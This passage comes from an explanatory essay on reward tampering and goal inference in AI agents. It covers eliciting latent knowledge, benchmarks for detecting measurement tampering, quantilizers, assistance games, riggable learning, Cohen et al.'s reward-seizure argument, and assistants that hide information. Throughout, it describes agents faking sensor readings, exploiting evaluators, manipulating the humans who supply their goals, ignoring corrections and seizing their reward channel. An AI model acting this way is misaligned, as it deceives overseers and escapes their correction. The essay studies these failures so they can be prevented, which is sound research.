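On Wall, the planner failed because its model was wrong, and correcting the model nearly solved the problem. In the vault, the predictor is right about what the cameras will show. Improving it could make things worse, because a weaker one might not predict that the photograph would work.

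The predictor may also contain the information that people need, because it might have to represent that the thief has taken the diamond in order to forecast the images correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore consider training a second program, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. People would train the reporter on cases where they know whether the diamond is safe.

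But two different reporters would give correct answers in all those cases. One reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, and the other reports what a person would believe after looking at the images. The reporters disagree only when the images fool people, and people can't label those cases correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe how each of many training strategies might still produce the wrong reporter, and they found none that they could show would always work.

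### Detecting a faked measurement

Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied part of this problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets, including one about diamonds in vaults. Each text comes with several measurements meant to show whether some outcome occurred, such as sensor readings for whether the diamond is still there. In some texts, something has interfered with the measurements.

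A detector gets one set of examples known to be free of tampering and another that may contain it. When every measurement indicates success, the detector must decide whether the success is real, without having seen the true answers for the second set. Some techniques learn from cases where the measurements disagree, since a partly successful tampering attempt may resemble a completely successful one.

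Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets, but none achieved the best possible performance. This suggests that a language model's internal state contains some usable information about tampering.

The test is easier in one respect than guarding the SmartVault would be, because its examples were fixed in advance and no search had selected them to get past the detector. If engineers made the detector part of the vault's score, the search would favour plans that the detector wrongly approved. They could instead use the detector only to raise an alarm. But if they reran the search after each alarm until none sounded, they would still be selecting for undetected tampering.

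### Is this wireheading?

The planner on Wall doesn't wirehead, because it doesn't tamper with its evaluator or its sensors. Its plan scores well in the world model but fails when executed. This is similar to evaluator error exploitation, except that the error is in the world model, and the evaluator correctly scores a predicted future that won't happen.

The SmartVault wireheads by input tampering when it puts the photograph in front of the camera. Letting the thief swap the diamond for a glass copy would instead be evaluator error exploitation in the strict sense, because the camera would show exactly what was in the vault and the person judging the image would mistake the glass for diamond.

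| Plan | Predicted result | Result as measured afterwards | Task done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross to the other room with oversized actions | Success | Failure | No |
| Let the thief leave a glass copy | Success | Success | No |
| Put a photograph in front of the camera | Success | Success | No |

The search ranks these plans only by predicted score, so whether the top-ranked plan involves tampering depends on which flaw is easiest to exploit. The same search program might be able to cover a camera if it controls a robot arm, but not if it controls only a dot in a simulated room with no camera.

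For an engineer, the most important difference is whether the measured results reveal the failure. When a plan visibly fails, the agent can plan again and its designers can correct the model. With a photograph in front of the camera, the images match the predictor's forecast exactly. LeCun advises adjusting the world model or the critic when planning doesn't produce the predicted outcome, but here nothing would trigger an adjustment. A critic that learned from the camera's images would even learn to favor using the photograph.

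### Turner's case against searching for highly rated plans

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that it is a mistake to design agents to find whatever plan an evaluator rates most highly. He makes this argument in two forum posts from 2022, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* and *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. Plans are inputs to the evaluator, and a powerful search over all possible plans will find some that make the evaluator malfunction. The evaluator would have to be right about every plan the search could reach, including plans designed to mislead it. Turner doubts that anyone can build such an evaluator, even by simulating a wise and careful person.

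Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. They may behave alike at first, but only the second child has a reason to look for ways to fool his mother. Turner would rather have an agent that wants diamonds than one that wants its plans to get a high diamond rating. An agent that wants diamonds may still evaluate its plans, and its judgement may be unreliable in strange cases. But it would try to avoid those cases, because being fooled would leave it with fewer diamonds.

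Turner's objection to LeCun's architecture is stronger than Byrnes's. Byrnes thinks the design might work if someone found the right intrinsic cost. If Turner is right, almost any cost people could write will have errors, and a design that searches for the lowest cost will find them once the search is powerful enough.

One reply is that an agent with the right motives has the same problem. If the agent that wants diamonds compares 1,000 plans using its own imperfect judgement, it will still tend to choose one that it overrates, even if it isn't looking for errors, just as the planner on Wall wasn't trying to fool its model. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a post written in response to Byrnes, makes the related point that a plan other people would call a disaster may look to the AI like a brilliantly unconventional solution. The post adds that people are prone to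 the same mistake, and concludes that the problem is unsolved even for humans.

A weaker form of Turner's argument survives this reply. An agent that cares about the result and knows its judgement is unreliable has a reason to check surprising plans, ask for advice or stop searching early, while an agent that only wants a high rating does not. But nobody knows how to ensure that training produces the first kind of agent, and the two may behave identically until the second finds an exploit.

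Another reply is to keep the evaluator and weaken the search, as Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10% of the plans it might ordinarily consider, rather than taking the plan with the best score. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, about two are faulty. The maximiser picks a faulty plan 86% of the time, and the average true value of its choice is 0.9. A quantilizer picking at random from the top 100 gets a faulty plan only about 2% of the time, and its average is about 1.7.

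This is safer, but it gives up the best sound plans along with the faulty ones. It also works only while faulty plans are rare among those the agent considers. LeCun's architecture includes an actor, a network that proposes actions for the planner to consider. If engineers trained the actor on plans that appeared to succeed, plans that fooled a camera with a photograph would count as successes, and faulty plans would become more common with each round of training.

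## Agents that infer their goal from people

A planner like LeCun's needs someone to write its cost function, and a strong search tends to find any mistakes in it. Designers could instead have the agent infer its goal from people, an approach called value learning. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who also proposed the observation-utility maximiser. Everitt and Hutter describe value learning as an attempt to combine the flexibility of rewards, which people can give without writing down what they want, with a goal that concerns the state of the world.

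### Averaging over possible goals

In Dewey's approach, the agent has a set of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. It scores an action like this:

value of an action = sum over possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (average utility of the outcome)

The average covers the candidate utility functions, each weighted by the probability the agent would give it after seeing the evidence in that outcome.

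Suppose a gardening robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want a lawn or a vegetable bed. The robot is better at lawns, so a lawn is worth 10 to an owner who wants one, and a vegetable bed is worth 4 to an owner who wants one. Either is worth 0 to an owner who wanted the other. If the robot starts without asking, a lawn is worth 5 on average and a vegetable bed 2. If it can ask first and get an honest answer, its average rises to (10 + 4)/2 = 7. The robot therefore has a reason to ask, even though nobody rewards it for asking.

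The evidence can also come from people's behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan that some researchers discussed, which was to apply these methods to a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function that represents human values, and then train an AI to maximise it. This plan does all the inference in advance and ends with an ordinary reward function, so it brings back the reward channel. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to address some of the plan's problems by proposing a setup in which the AI keeps learning about the goal while it acts.

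### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their setup cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a human and an assistant. At the start, chance picks a goal, θ, and shows it only to the human. Both players then act in the same world, and they share one score. In the notation of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, the score is

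expected total = average of the sum over steps *t* of γ^(*t* − 1) × reward(state, human's action, assistant's action; θ)

where γ is the discount factor. Although the formula contains a reward, the assistant doesn't see it during the game. It sees the state of the world and the human's actions, and has to work out the rest.

This removes any incentive to change θ. Chance determines θ before the assistant acts, so no arrow in the causal diagram runs from the assistant's actions to θ. If the owner wants vegetables, nothing the robot does can make a lawn worth 10.

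But the game achieves this by assuming that θ never changes, and real people change their minds. If designers define the goal as whatever the person wants at the end, the assistant could gain by changing what the person wants, which recreates the hard problem of wireheading.

Although the assistant can't change θ, it can also influence its goal data by affecting what the human sees, says and does. Whether it gains by doing so depends on how it turns the data into beliefs.

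### Rigging the answer

If the gardening robot asks its question neutrally, the owner answers truthfully. If it asks "You'd like a nice lawn, wouldn't you?", an owner who wants a lawn says yes, and so do 80% of owners who want vegetables. The leading question therefore gets the answer "lawn" 90% of the time.

If the robot takes every answer at face value, it expects the leading question to be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, compared with 7 for the neutral one. If it accounts for how it asked, the answer "lawn" raises the probability that the owner wants a lawn only from 50% to about 56%. Planting a lawn after that answer satisfies the 50% of owners who want one, and the robot also satisfies the 10% who ask for vegetables, so the leading question is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4.

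| Question | Chance of the answer "lawn" | Value if the robot takes answers at face value | Value if it allows for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 7 | 7 |
| Leading | 90% | 9.4 | 5.4 |

Stuart Armstrong and his coauthors call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change the conclusion it should expect to reach on average. The face-value robot's process is riggable, since the leading question raises its expected final probability for "lawn" from 50% to 90%. A process is uninfluenceable if it only learns about facts that don't depend on what the agent does. The other robot's process is uninfluenceable. After the leading question, its probability for "lawn" ends up at 56% nine times in ten and at 0% otherwise, which averages to the original 50%.

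A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it is considering. Suppose the leading question takes so long that asking it loses 1 point whatever the owner wants. The face-value robot would still ask it, because it expects 8.4 points if it does and 7 if it doesn't. But an owner who wants a lawn gets 9 points instead of 10, and an owner who wants vegetables gets slightly below 0 on average instead of 4. The robot makes a choice that is worse for either owner because it expects to end up with the easier goal.

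This is like the hedonistic agent that replaces its utility function with an easier one, except that the robot gets the easier goal through the evidence it uses to infer its goal, without changing its own code.

### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter proposed a way to prevent wireheading. People could steer the agent with ordinary rewards, but the agent would treat each reward as evidence about a true utility function.

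In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to some state of the world, and gets one reward. A person or a program, such as a chess judge, evaluates the state and issues an inner reward equal to the state's true utility. A delusion function, which works like Ring and Orseau's box, then converts the inner reward into the reward the agent observes. For example, if the agent has jammed its sensor at 1, the function turns every inner reward into 1.

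Treating rewards as evidence doesn't help by itself. In one of their examples, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position or lose, and it considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Neutral position | Loss | Agent's initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Losing is good | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The agent can lose on purpose and jam its sensor at 1. Only the second function gives a loss a reward of 1, so the agent would become certain that losing is good. By that standard, its plan scores 1, while a neutral position scores 0. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further restrictions, such an agent gives every action the same value as a plain reward maximiser does, so treating the reward as evidence does not remove the risk.

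Their remedy lets the agent take an action only if two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to. The first uses the agent's model of the world, including its sensors, to predict the probability of *seeing* each reward. The second uses its beliefs about the goal to predict the probability that the state *deserves* each reward. The rule bans jamming the sensor because the agent would be certain to see a reward of 1 but gives only a 1/3 probability that the state deserves it. The rule would also ban the gardening robot's leading question, because owners answer "lawn" 90% of the time although only half of them want one.

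Under this rule, no permitted action can shift the agent's expected belief about its goal:

probability of a goal now = average of its probability afterwards, over the rewards the agent might see

The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. An agent that tampers is like someone who decides to look and holds a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

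The restriction also simplifies the value of an action:

value of an action = sum over states of (probability of the state) × (utility of the state, averaged over goals with their present probabilities)

The formula no longer includes the observed reward. Losing now scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the chess agent prefers the neutral position.

Over several steps, an agent that maximised this formula directly, without the rule, would score the future with the probabilities it has today. It might therefore try to stop itself from learning, as the realistic agent does. Everitt and Hutter's agent plans with the beliefs it will have later, and the restriction on its actions makes the two scores equal.

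A toy experiment tested the idea with five ordinary states and four delusion functions, one of which always showed the maximum reward of 3. A reinforcement learner always chose that delusion. The restricted agent inferred its initial beliefs about the goal from two states that the designers knew to be free of tampering. With most settings, the rule then allowed it to choose only states without any delusion. The agents could reach any state in a single step, so the experiment checks the mathematics more than it shows how a real system would behave.

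The rule's main attraction is that designers don't have to list the ways an agent might tamper, because the agent only has to compare two probabilities. But designers still have to give the agent beliefs about the goal that match its predictions of reward whenever nobody has tampered, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this robustly. They also assume that at least one action always passes the test. If every sensor is a little unreliable, perhaps none will, and they don't know how well an approximate version of the rule would work.

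Some tampering also passes the test. Both utility functions predict a reward of 0 in the neutral position, so a sensor stuck at 0 doesn't change the predictions. The agent gains nothing from such tampering, but the rule doesn't stop it from happening by accident.

### Direct learning and counterfactual goals

In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analysed two designs that make learning uninfluenceable without banning any actions.

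One approach is direct learning, which an assistant does in an assistance game. The agent tries to maximise the true goal and uses the data from people only to find out what that goal is. Its score depends on the goal and the state of the world, but not on the data. Everitt and colleagues show that the only incentive such an agent can have to influence the data is to make them more informative about the goal. This is why the robot that accounts for how its question affects the answer prefers the neutral question.

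The result holds only if the data is private, like the evaluator in current-evaluator planning, and gives information only about the goal. Even then, an incentive to get more information can be undesirable. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

The other design uses a counterfactual goal. The designers choose a fixed, harmless policy, such as asking a neutral question and waiting for the answer. The agent then pursues the goal it would have learned by following that policy, whatever it actually does. If the gardening robot asks a leading question and hears "lawn", it gains nothing, because the answer doesn't change what the owner would have said to a neutral question.

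This approach also has a drawback, which is that the agent may ignore real corrections. Suppose the robot starts on a lawn and floods the neighbour's cellar, and the owner tells it to stop. Under the harmless policy, the robot would have stood by the back door, the cellar would not have flooded, and the owner would never have given that order, so the robot might ignore it. Everitt and colleagues note that a direct learner may also ignore a correction if it judges that the correction carries no information about the goal. Ignoring a correction is sometimes right, because people do give mistaken instructions, but the agent's own judgement may be mistaken.

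A suggested compromise is to let the user replace the whole learning process, and to have the agent ignore that possibility when it plans, so that it has no incentive to resist. If the inference goes wrong, the user can swap in a process that always returns the current goal. The agent then becomes an ordinary current-evaluator planner that ignores changes.

### The assumption that no data can correct

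A direct learner needs a likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of each piece of data under each possible goal. For the gardening robot, the likelihood specifies how often an owner who wants vegetables will answer "lawn". The robot's conclusions all depend on this rule and the probabilities it started with.

The robot can't correct a bad rule by collecting more data, as a learner normally could, because it never observes what an owner really wants. Suppose it asks a thousand owners the leading question and 900 say "lawn". Perhaps 500 want lawns and another 400 are being polite, or perhaps 900 want lawns and everybody is honest. Both explanations fit the answers equally well. The robot could compare these answers with the answers to a neutral question, but only if it already assumes that people answer neutral questions honestly. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that the designers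 have to specify the likelihood themselves.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested deriving the likelihood from the assumption that people are roughly rational, meaning that they are more likely to do something the more it helps them achieve their goal. If the agent has tricked or pressured its user, or altered the recording, there is no reason to expect the data to look like a rational person pursuing a goal. A learner with this likelihood will still treat the data as if it did. Its learning is uninfluenceable on paper, but in practice the designers have built a robot that takes answers at face value.

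The counterfactual design partly avoids this problem. The agent has to predict what the owner *would have said*, which it can learn to do because people's answers are observable. But the designers then have to choose a harmless policy under which people's answers are worth following.

A wrong likelihood can do damage without tampering. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Each shape has four blocks, and two are already in place, one on top of the other. The correct shape needs a block at the side next. The wrong shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

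The person places a block at the side. The robot assumes that people simply do whatever advances their goal. Someone who wanted the right shape would certainly have made this move, and someone who wanted the wrong shape would have made it half the time. If the robot's probability for the right shape was *b*, it becomes

new probability = 2*b*/(1 + *b*).

If *b* was 30%, the new probability is only 46%. The robot still thinks the wrong shape is more likely, so it finishes that shape by putting a block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have finished the wrong shape by placing one at the side. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person can't stop it in time.

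Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose fixing this by changing the likelihood so that the robot assumes the person is choosing moves partly to teach it. Someone who wanted the wrong shape could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so when the person makes the same move as before and places a block at the side, the robot can now conclude that they want the right shape. They prove that this works in one step for a certain class of games.

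Other researchers have worried that such a robot will go wrong when people aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it is at least more responsive to what people do, whether or not it models them accurately. That seems right for the block game, where the alternative is a robot that nobody can redirect. The reply is less clearly right for a robot that mistakes a careless move for a deliberate message.

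### The message and the thing it refers to

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an idealised agent learning about its goal from its observations can never tell whether the goal is the message it receives or the thing the message is about.

Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is, which assumes away the difficulty of measuring goodness. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent learns which actions make the number go up.

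The agent could explain its data by supposing that the number on the box counts, or that the number the camera records does. The two explanations make identical predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. If the second is right, the best plan is to hold a card reading "1" in front of the lens.

The argument has several premises:

1. **The agent thinks of both explanations.** Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a human at coming up with hypotheses about how its environment works.
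2. **It has no strong bias towards the explanation that its designers intended.** A strong enough bias could outweigh the evidence.
3. **It can cheaply find out which is right.** It could hold up a card for a moment. The number reaching the agent would follow the card, which counts against the first explanation. No experiment can count against the second, because the agent only ever learns about its goal through the message.
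4. **It chooses its actions to achieve whatever its evidence says the goal is.** An agent that only cared about the next few seconds might not find the plan worthwhile.
5. **It is able to take control of the message.** It may also need to stop people from taking control back.

The last premise makes the conclusion alarming. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues think a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

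Critics, including Alex Turner, mostly accept the first premise and reject the fourth. They doubt that an advanced agent would use its rewards to learn what to pursue. Training may give an agent goals of its own, and the agent would then use its observations only to work out how to achieve them. One critic gives the example of a monk who refuses narcotics, as Hibbard refuses methamphetamine, because they would change what he cares about. Quintin Pope adds that such an agent might still seize control of its reward, but only to protect its goals from further training.

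Cohen has replied that a game-playing agent will behave like a reward maximiser, whatever its deeper reasons, if it keeps refining its idea of success according to the reward it observes and then pursues success. A critic answered that someone who enjoys a video game wants a high score but not one that comes from cheating, so this player would behave differently from a reward maximiser once cheating became possible. The disagreement is largely about what training produces, which the argument from idealised agents can't settle. That argument is much stronger for an agent explicitly built to learn its goal from a signal, because the fourth premise is then true by design.

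The argument may also apply to assistance games. Cohen and colleagues list inverse reinforcement learning among the approaches that concern them. An assistant also learns about its goal through a physical channel, such as a microphone that records what its owner says, so it could in principle conclude that its goal is to produce certain recordings.

The designers of an assistance game can prevent this by leaving such goals off the list of candidates. If the only candidates are a lawn and a vegetable bed, no evidence will convince the robot that it should fill its microphone with the word "lawn". This denies the second premise, but it works only if the designers can write a list that includes what people want and leaves out goals about the channel. That is easy for a garden, though designers who use a learned representation of everything a person might care about may not know what is on the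 list.

### When a perfectly aligned assistant hides information

Even an assistant that shares the human's goal exactly may have reasons to interfere with what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which neither player can see everything.

In the paper's definition, an action by the assistant interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if somebody could produce the second from the first without knowing anything else about the world. For example, a sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred copy, because anyone with the sharp one could blur it.

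Emmons and colleagues found three reasons for an optimal assistant to interfere.

An assistant may hide information because it knows something the human doesn't. Suppose a person is choosing between two products, and the assistant knows that one is defective but can't say so. It can only show or hide each product's page. If it hides the defective product's page, a person who understands the assistant's habits will choose the other product. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes hide information in this way, even when the human also acts optimally.

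Hiding the page can help because the person learns more from the assistant's overall pattern of showing and hiding than they lose from the missing page, even though extra information should never hurt someone who uses it well. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal solution never interferes if interference is defined for the assistant's whole policy instead of for single actions.

An assistant may hide information from a human to learn what she prefers. Suppose a commuter can take a fast road or a scenic one. If she can see that the scenic road has a traffic jam today, she takes the fast one, and the assistant learns nothing about her tastes. If the assistant hides the traffic report, her choice reveals whether she cares about the view, and the assistant can use this knowledge for years. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive to hide information can arise when the human considers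 only the immediate result of each decision. It disappears if the human plays optimally or can tell the assistant what she wants.

**The human makes mistakes.** In a common model of human error, a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its apparent value, so errors are more likely when the options look close. Suppose option A is worth 8 and option B is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6, so A is always better. A person who can see B's value wrongly chooses B about 12% of the time when it is worth 6 and almost never when it is worth 2, or about 6% overall. The assistant can help by hiding B's value, because B then seems to be worth 4 and the person chooses it only about 2% of the time.

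The paper's experiment looked at the tradeoff in the first case. By hiding things, the assistant could communicate what it knew, but it also destroyed information the human could have used. The more the assistant knew that the human didn't, the stronger its incentive to interfere.

None of this is wireheading, because the assistant isn't raising a measure at the expense of the task, and an optimal assistant's interference benefits the human by definition. Emmons and colleagues also avoid calling it deception. They show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, although with more uncertainty.

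But the commuter's assistant is manipulating its goal data to make the data more informative, which is the one incentive that Everitt and colleagues could not rule out for direct learners. The results also make oversight harder. Because even a perfectly aligned assistant may hide things, an observer can't treat hiding alone as a sign that something has gone wrong, and has to know why the assistant did it. In practice, assistants will be imperfectly aligned, and Emmons and colleagues warn that interference by such assistants might harm the human.

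### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, assistance games were mostly theoretical because solving them takes too much computation. Earlier experiments used around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a human player has the plan of a house, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help build it.

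Their system, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the plan and the human's next actions, then searches for helpful moves. They first tested it with a simulated human that imitated recorded players. Alone, the simulated human completed 71% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With AssistanceZero's help, it placed or broke 158 blocks, and the two completed 80% of the house. Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also responded to corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others.

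Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant's success depends on the human's true goal and not on human feedback. This follows from the definition of the game and is an advantage over training on ratings from people who can be fooled. The claim is compatible with the results of Emmons and colleagues, whose assistants hide information without working against the human's goal.

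The experiment doesn't test the claim. The assistant could only move around and place or break blocks, and the simulated human acted on the full state of the grid, so the assistant couldn't hide or falsify what the human saw. Training also used a reward channel. The simulator had the plan of each house, and it gave a point for every correct block and subtracted one for every mistake. The assistant couldn't access this calculation from inside the game. After training, it worked without any reward, but it had learned to interpret people through rewards computed from the correct plans.

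Small changes to the score can bring back a bad incentive. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, to make learning easier for a rival training method. They point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

The likelihood problem also remains, because an assistant needs a model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Those that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real players badly. The best results came from combining imitation with planning, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. Designers can check such a model in Minecraft because they gave the players the plans, so they know what each player was trying to build. Outside a game, designers rarely know what people are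 trying to do.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning methods for assistance games that the same two players repeat many times. The assistant sees only the human's actions, and the methods are judged by how far the pair falls short of the best joint strategy in hindsight.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in the same way. One language model would play a person with a task, another would play the assistant, and a third would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still get a low score from the judge. Having the judge do the evaluation protects the person, but it would give the assistant an incentive to fool the judge instead.

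## Active inference and planning as inference: goals stored as probabilities

An assistant that infers its goal from people uses probabilities to represent what it knows about the goal. Two other methods represent the goal itself as a probability. In planning as inference, a program assumes it will succeed and works out which actions would then be probable. In active inference, an agent looks for plans whose predicted results are close to its preference prior. But a probability normally measures how likely something is, and a program that also uses probabilities to represent what is desirable can confuse the two.

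### Planning as inference

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the method. The program starts with a model of how the world responds to actions. Levine adds a variable for each step that is either true or false and stands for success. Its probability depends on the payoff:

probability of success at a step = exp(payoff at that step)

Here exp(*x*) means *e* raised to the power *x*. A probability can't be greater than 1, so the designer subtracts a constant from every payoff to make them all zero or negative. The program then assumes success at every step, and asks what probably happened, much as a doctor reasons from a symptom back to its cause. For any sequence of states and actions, the answer is

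probability given success ∝ (probability that the world produces the sequence) × exp(total payoff along it)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Before it assumes success, the program treats all actions as equally probable. Afterwards, it acts according to their new probabilities.

This works well if the world has no randomness, because every sequence that can happen then has the same first factor, so the one with the highest payoff is the most probable. Levine shows that, in this case, the program solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an added bonus for varied behaviour.

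The payoff is a reward function in another form. Whatever the notation, the program has a reward channel if something outside it computes the payoff and sends it in, but it is a planner with an evaluator if it computes the payoff of imagined futures itself.

### Wishful belief

The method goes wrong when outcomes are partly a matter of luck. Suppose a safe act always pays 1, and a risky act pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. On average the risky act pays 0.5, so the safe act is better. The program gives each act a weight:

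safe act: exp(1) ≈ 2.7

risky act: 0.1 × exp(5) + 0.9 × exp(0) ≈ 14.8 + 0.9 = 15.7

(Subtracting a constant from the payoffs would shrink both weights by the same factor.) The program picks the risky act with probability 15.7/(2.7 + 15.7) = 0.85. Winning accounts for 14.8 of the risky act's weight of 15.7, so the program also assigns a probability of 0.94 to winning if it takes the risky act.

The program assumes that it succeeds, and the most likely way for that to happen is that it takes the risky act and gets lucky. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) attributes this mistake to assuming that the agent can control the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to its actions, when it can control only the actions.

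More experience wouldn't help, because the program's model already contains the correct probability of 0.1. The program would keep making the same choice and lose nine times out of ten.

The same error makes a program skip worthwhile precautions. Suppose a precaution costs 1, and without it there is an even chance of an accident that costs 5. Skipping the precaution costs 2.5 on average, but the program skips it with probability 0.58 and then assigns a probability of over 99% to there being no accident.

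Levine's remedy uses variational inference, which replaces an exact answer with the closest one of a permitted form. Here, the program may adjust the probabilities of its actions but must leave the dynamics as they are. This changes how it values an act:

| Method | Value of an act | Safe | Risky | Chance of choosing the safe act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume success, adjust everything | ln(average of exp(payoff)) | 1 | 2.76 | 0.15 |
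| Assume success, adjust only the actions | average payoff | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The corrected program still takes the risky act 38% of the time, but it no longer predicts that it will win. The remaining randomness comes from the bonus for varied behaviour and shrinks as the payoffs grow. With payoffs ten times as large, the corrected program would choose the safe act 99% of the time, while the original would almost certainly choose the risky one.

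### Which question should the program ask?

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, point out that researchers have used the phrase "planning as inference" for several different calculations. They compare these with a further type, which they argue is the right one for planning:

| Type of inference | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Marginal | The overall probability of success, added up over all actions and outcomes |
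| Maximum a posteriori | The single most probable sequence of actions and outcomes, given success |
| Marginal maximum a posteriori | The fixed sequence of actions that makes success most probable, allowing for all outcomes |
| Planning | The best policy, which can choose each action after seeing what has happened so far |

The last two differ when the agent can react to what it observes. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two doors is unlocked, and the agent sees the result when it reaches the doors. An agent following a fixed sequence of actions gets through half the time, while one following a policy that depends on the result always gets through. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the older types are adequate only when the world has little randomness.

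However, using the right type of inference doesn't by itself prevent wishful belief. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues score a policy by

(1/λ) × ln(average of exp(λ × total payoff))

where λ sets the appetite for risk. With λ = 1, this gives the risky act 2.76 again. As λ approaches 0, the score approaches the average payoff. In this example, the safe act scores higher as long as λ is below about 0.3.

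A program with wishful beliefs isn't wireheading, because it hasn't tampered with its evaluator or inputs. Its payoffs and model may both be correct, and the error is in how it combines them. That makes the error unusually easy to fix, because designers can find it by reading the formula and correct it without knowing anything about the task.

### How active inference scores a plan

Active inference comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators, who proposed in the mid-2000s that perception, learning and action all serve a single objective. The agent first works out what state the world is probably in. It looks for beliefs with low variational free energy:

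free energy = (distance of the new beliefs from the old ones) − (how well the new beliefs explain the observations)

To plan, the agent imagines the results of each sequence of actions and computes an expected free energy. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write it, for each future step, as

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

**Risk** is the distance between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers. It is the sum over states of

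(predicted probability) × ln(predicted probability / preferred probability).

**Ambiguity** is how uncertain the agent would be about its next observation even if it knew the state of the world. A blurred camera, for example, gives ambiguous observations.

**Novelty** is how much the agent expects to learn about the way states produce observations and the way actions change states.

The agent adds these up over all the steps it looks ahead. It then gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−expected free energy − free energy), where the second term measures how badly the plan fits what the agent has seen so far.

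Suppose a robot's preference prior assigns a 90% probability to delivering a diamond. A plan with a 50% chance of delivering it has a risk of 0.51, and a plan with a 90% chance has a risk of 0. A plan certain to deliver it has a risk of 0.11, slightly worse than the 90% plan, because the robot is trying to match the distribution in its prior. To make the robot prefer certain delivery, the designer has to put nearly all the probability on delivery.

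The prior contains the same information as a reward function. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, including Friston, note in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) that active inference has no built-in reward, but that one can interpret the logarithm of a preferred probability as a reward. Torresan and colleagues think that choosing the prior is in effect the same as designing a reward function. Larger active inference systems commonly do have a reward channel because, according to Torresan and colleagues, they receive the reward from a standard test environment as one of their observations and have a prior that favours high values of it.

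Active inference can also produce wishful belief if the agent doesn't keep its preferences separate from its predictions. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues) shows that some earlier papers conflated the two. It quotes one that compares the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm what he already believes. Champion and colleagues instead define a forecast distribution of what the agent thinks will happen and a target distribution of what it wants. The forecast uses the agent's model of the world and never the target, so wanting an outcome can't make it look more likely.

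### The dark room

The best-known objection to active inference is that an agent that tries to avoid surprise could, it seems, do so most easily by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker does something similar when it sets its delusion box to show endless zeros.

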